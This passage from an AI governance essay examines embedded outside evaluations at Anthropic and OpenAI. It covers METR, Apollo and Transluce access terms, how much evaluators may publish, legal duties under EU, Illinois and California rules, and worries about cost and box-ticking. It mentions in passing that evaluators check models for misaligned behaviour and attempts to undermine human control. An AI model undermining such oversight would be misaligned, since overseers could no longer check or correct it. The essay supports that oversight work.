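In September the chief executives of both companies promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. By late November, Anthropic had gone further towards keeping this promise. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, and it has given up the right to block METR's publications.

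Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission, but those in the lowest, including SecureBio, need it. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

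On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve safety.

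ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors source code, training data and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. Critics say this falls well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

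In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That seems the most important gap for readers of system cards, who cannot check this themselves.

### Four levels of public reporting

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes four levels of public reporting. Evaluators can publish nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary of their findings, or a detailed report that includes their methods and evidence. More detail lets readers check the conclusions, but it takes longer to prepare and makes leaks of secrets more likely.

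A bare statement could leave the public worse informed than saying nothing would. Another evaluator might take it as confirmation of the developer's report, trust the report too much and skip tests it would otherwise have run.

One advantage of a statement is that it makes missing findings conspicuous. Under an exit clause, a developer could block an evaluator's findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the review. Readers could then suspect that the findings were bad, though a statement without findings would tell them very little if most reviews ended that way.

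The 2026 engagements vary widely in what the public gets to see.

| Engagement | What evaluators can publish |
|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring | A broad summary of a 61-page internal report, with no right to disclose what OpenAI redacted |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | A detailed report, from which OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Its own assessments, with redactions only in narrow categories and the right to comment on them |
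| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Two reports, but nothing that rests only on employees' statements unless OpenAI formally confirms it |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Its findings, except results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI allows it to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Such disclosures help readers judge reliability, because they can at least see where evidence is missing.

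*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely make it look bad, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affect its conclusions. Anthropic's reported terms with METR come closest to this. OpenAI's terms with Apollo also rule out redacting a finding just for being unfavourable, but OpenAI can remove the evidence behind it.

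### Legal duties to involve outsiders

All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that voluntary assessments expose cooperative developers to legal and reputational risks while sparing those that refuse. A law can also require a test that no evaluator would choose to run.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring outside tests. Developers sign it voluntarily, as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The version adopted in 2025 makes exceptions for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed, and for a developer that looks for qualified evaluators in good time but can't appoint any. The second exception could matter a lot because qualified evaluators are scarce.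 A developer that uses it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

In Illinois, the annual audit under SB 315 checks only whether a large developer complies with the law's requirements. One of these is to publish a framework describing how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore find a developer compliant without running any new tests of its models. Such an audit might still discourage exaggeration, but it doesn't replace the non-profit's eight weeks of cyber testing.

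California's SB 53 requires less. A large developer releasing a new frontier model must publish the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in its risk assessments, and it could comply by truthfully reporting that none were. Like a list of tests not run, this disclosure shows other evaluators where outside evidence is missing. Developers must also privately send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

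In the basic model, a duty to test makes the most difference when a test is all-or-nothing. In the earlier example, a report of precision 2 led the evaluator to skip such a test. Requiring the test would raise total precision from 3 to 7 and reduce the squared error by 0.19. This reduction would justify the test's cost of 0.3 if accuracy mattered at least 1.6 times as much to the public as to the evaluator.

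A law that requires a small amount of testing may change nothing when evaluators can choose how much to test. If an evaluator would do two units of testing anyway, requiring one has no effect. Developers might even come to treat the legal minimum as all the access they need to give.

### Cost, security and box-ticking

Outside assessments take up staff time, and according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the burden will probably be heavier for evaluators than for developers. Evaluators may have to move people from pre-release tests to embedded work. The six METR researchers at Anthropic make up more than a tenth of METR's staff, so embedded assessments, like system cards, could displace other outside tests.

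Standard contracts and a permanent presence would save some of the time evaluators now spend setting up each engagement. Growing demand could also help evaluators expand, though only as fast as they can find qualified people. In the meantime, evaluators could reserve embedded staff for questions nobody can answer from outside.

AI companies also fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. On-site work can reduce that risk, because evaluators use the company's devices and don't need credentials that attackers could steal over the internet. Contracts can also require evaluators to wait before joining a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. With strong enough restrictions, evaluators might pose less risk than the company's own employees, who may be free to move directly to a competitor.

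Security rules can also protect a developer from unwelcome findings. If evaluators can speak only to approved staff, they may never hear from the person who knows what went wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that developers grant any relevant access an evaluator requests or give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing.

The objection about box-ticking is harder to answer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says of METR's work, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. If he is right, readers may assume that METR has examined far more than it has.

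Six people may not need to check everything, though Krell is probably right that they can't. In the earlier inspection game, occasional checks were enough to deter inflation, provided that being caught had serious consequences. The same could apply to claims about safety practices if evaluators choose which ones to check and the developer can't predict their choice. Unannounced visits would help, and inspectors already use them in food hygiene and nuclear safeguards. If a developer negotiates the scope before the evaluators arrive, it knows which of its claims nobody will check.
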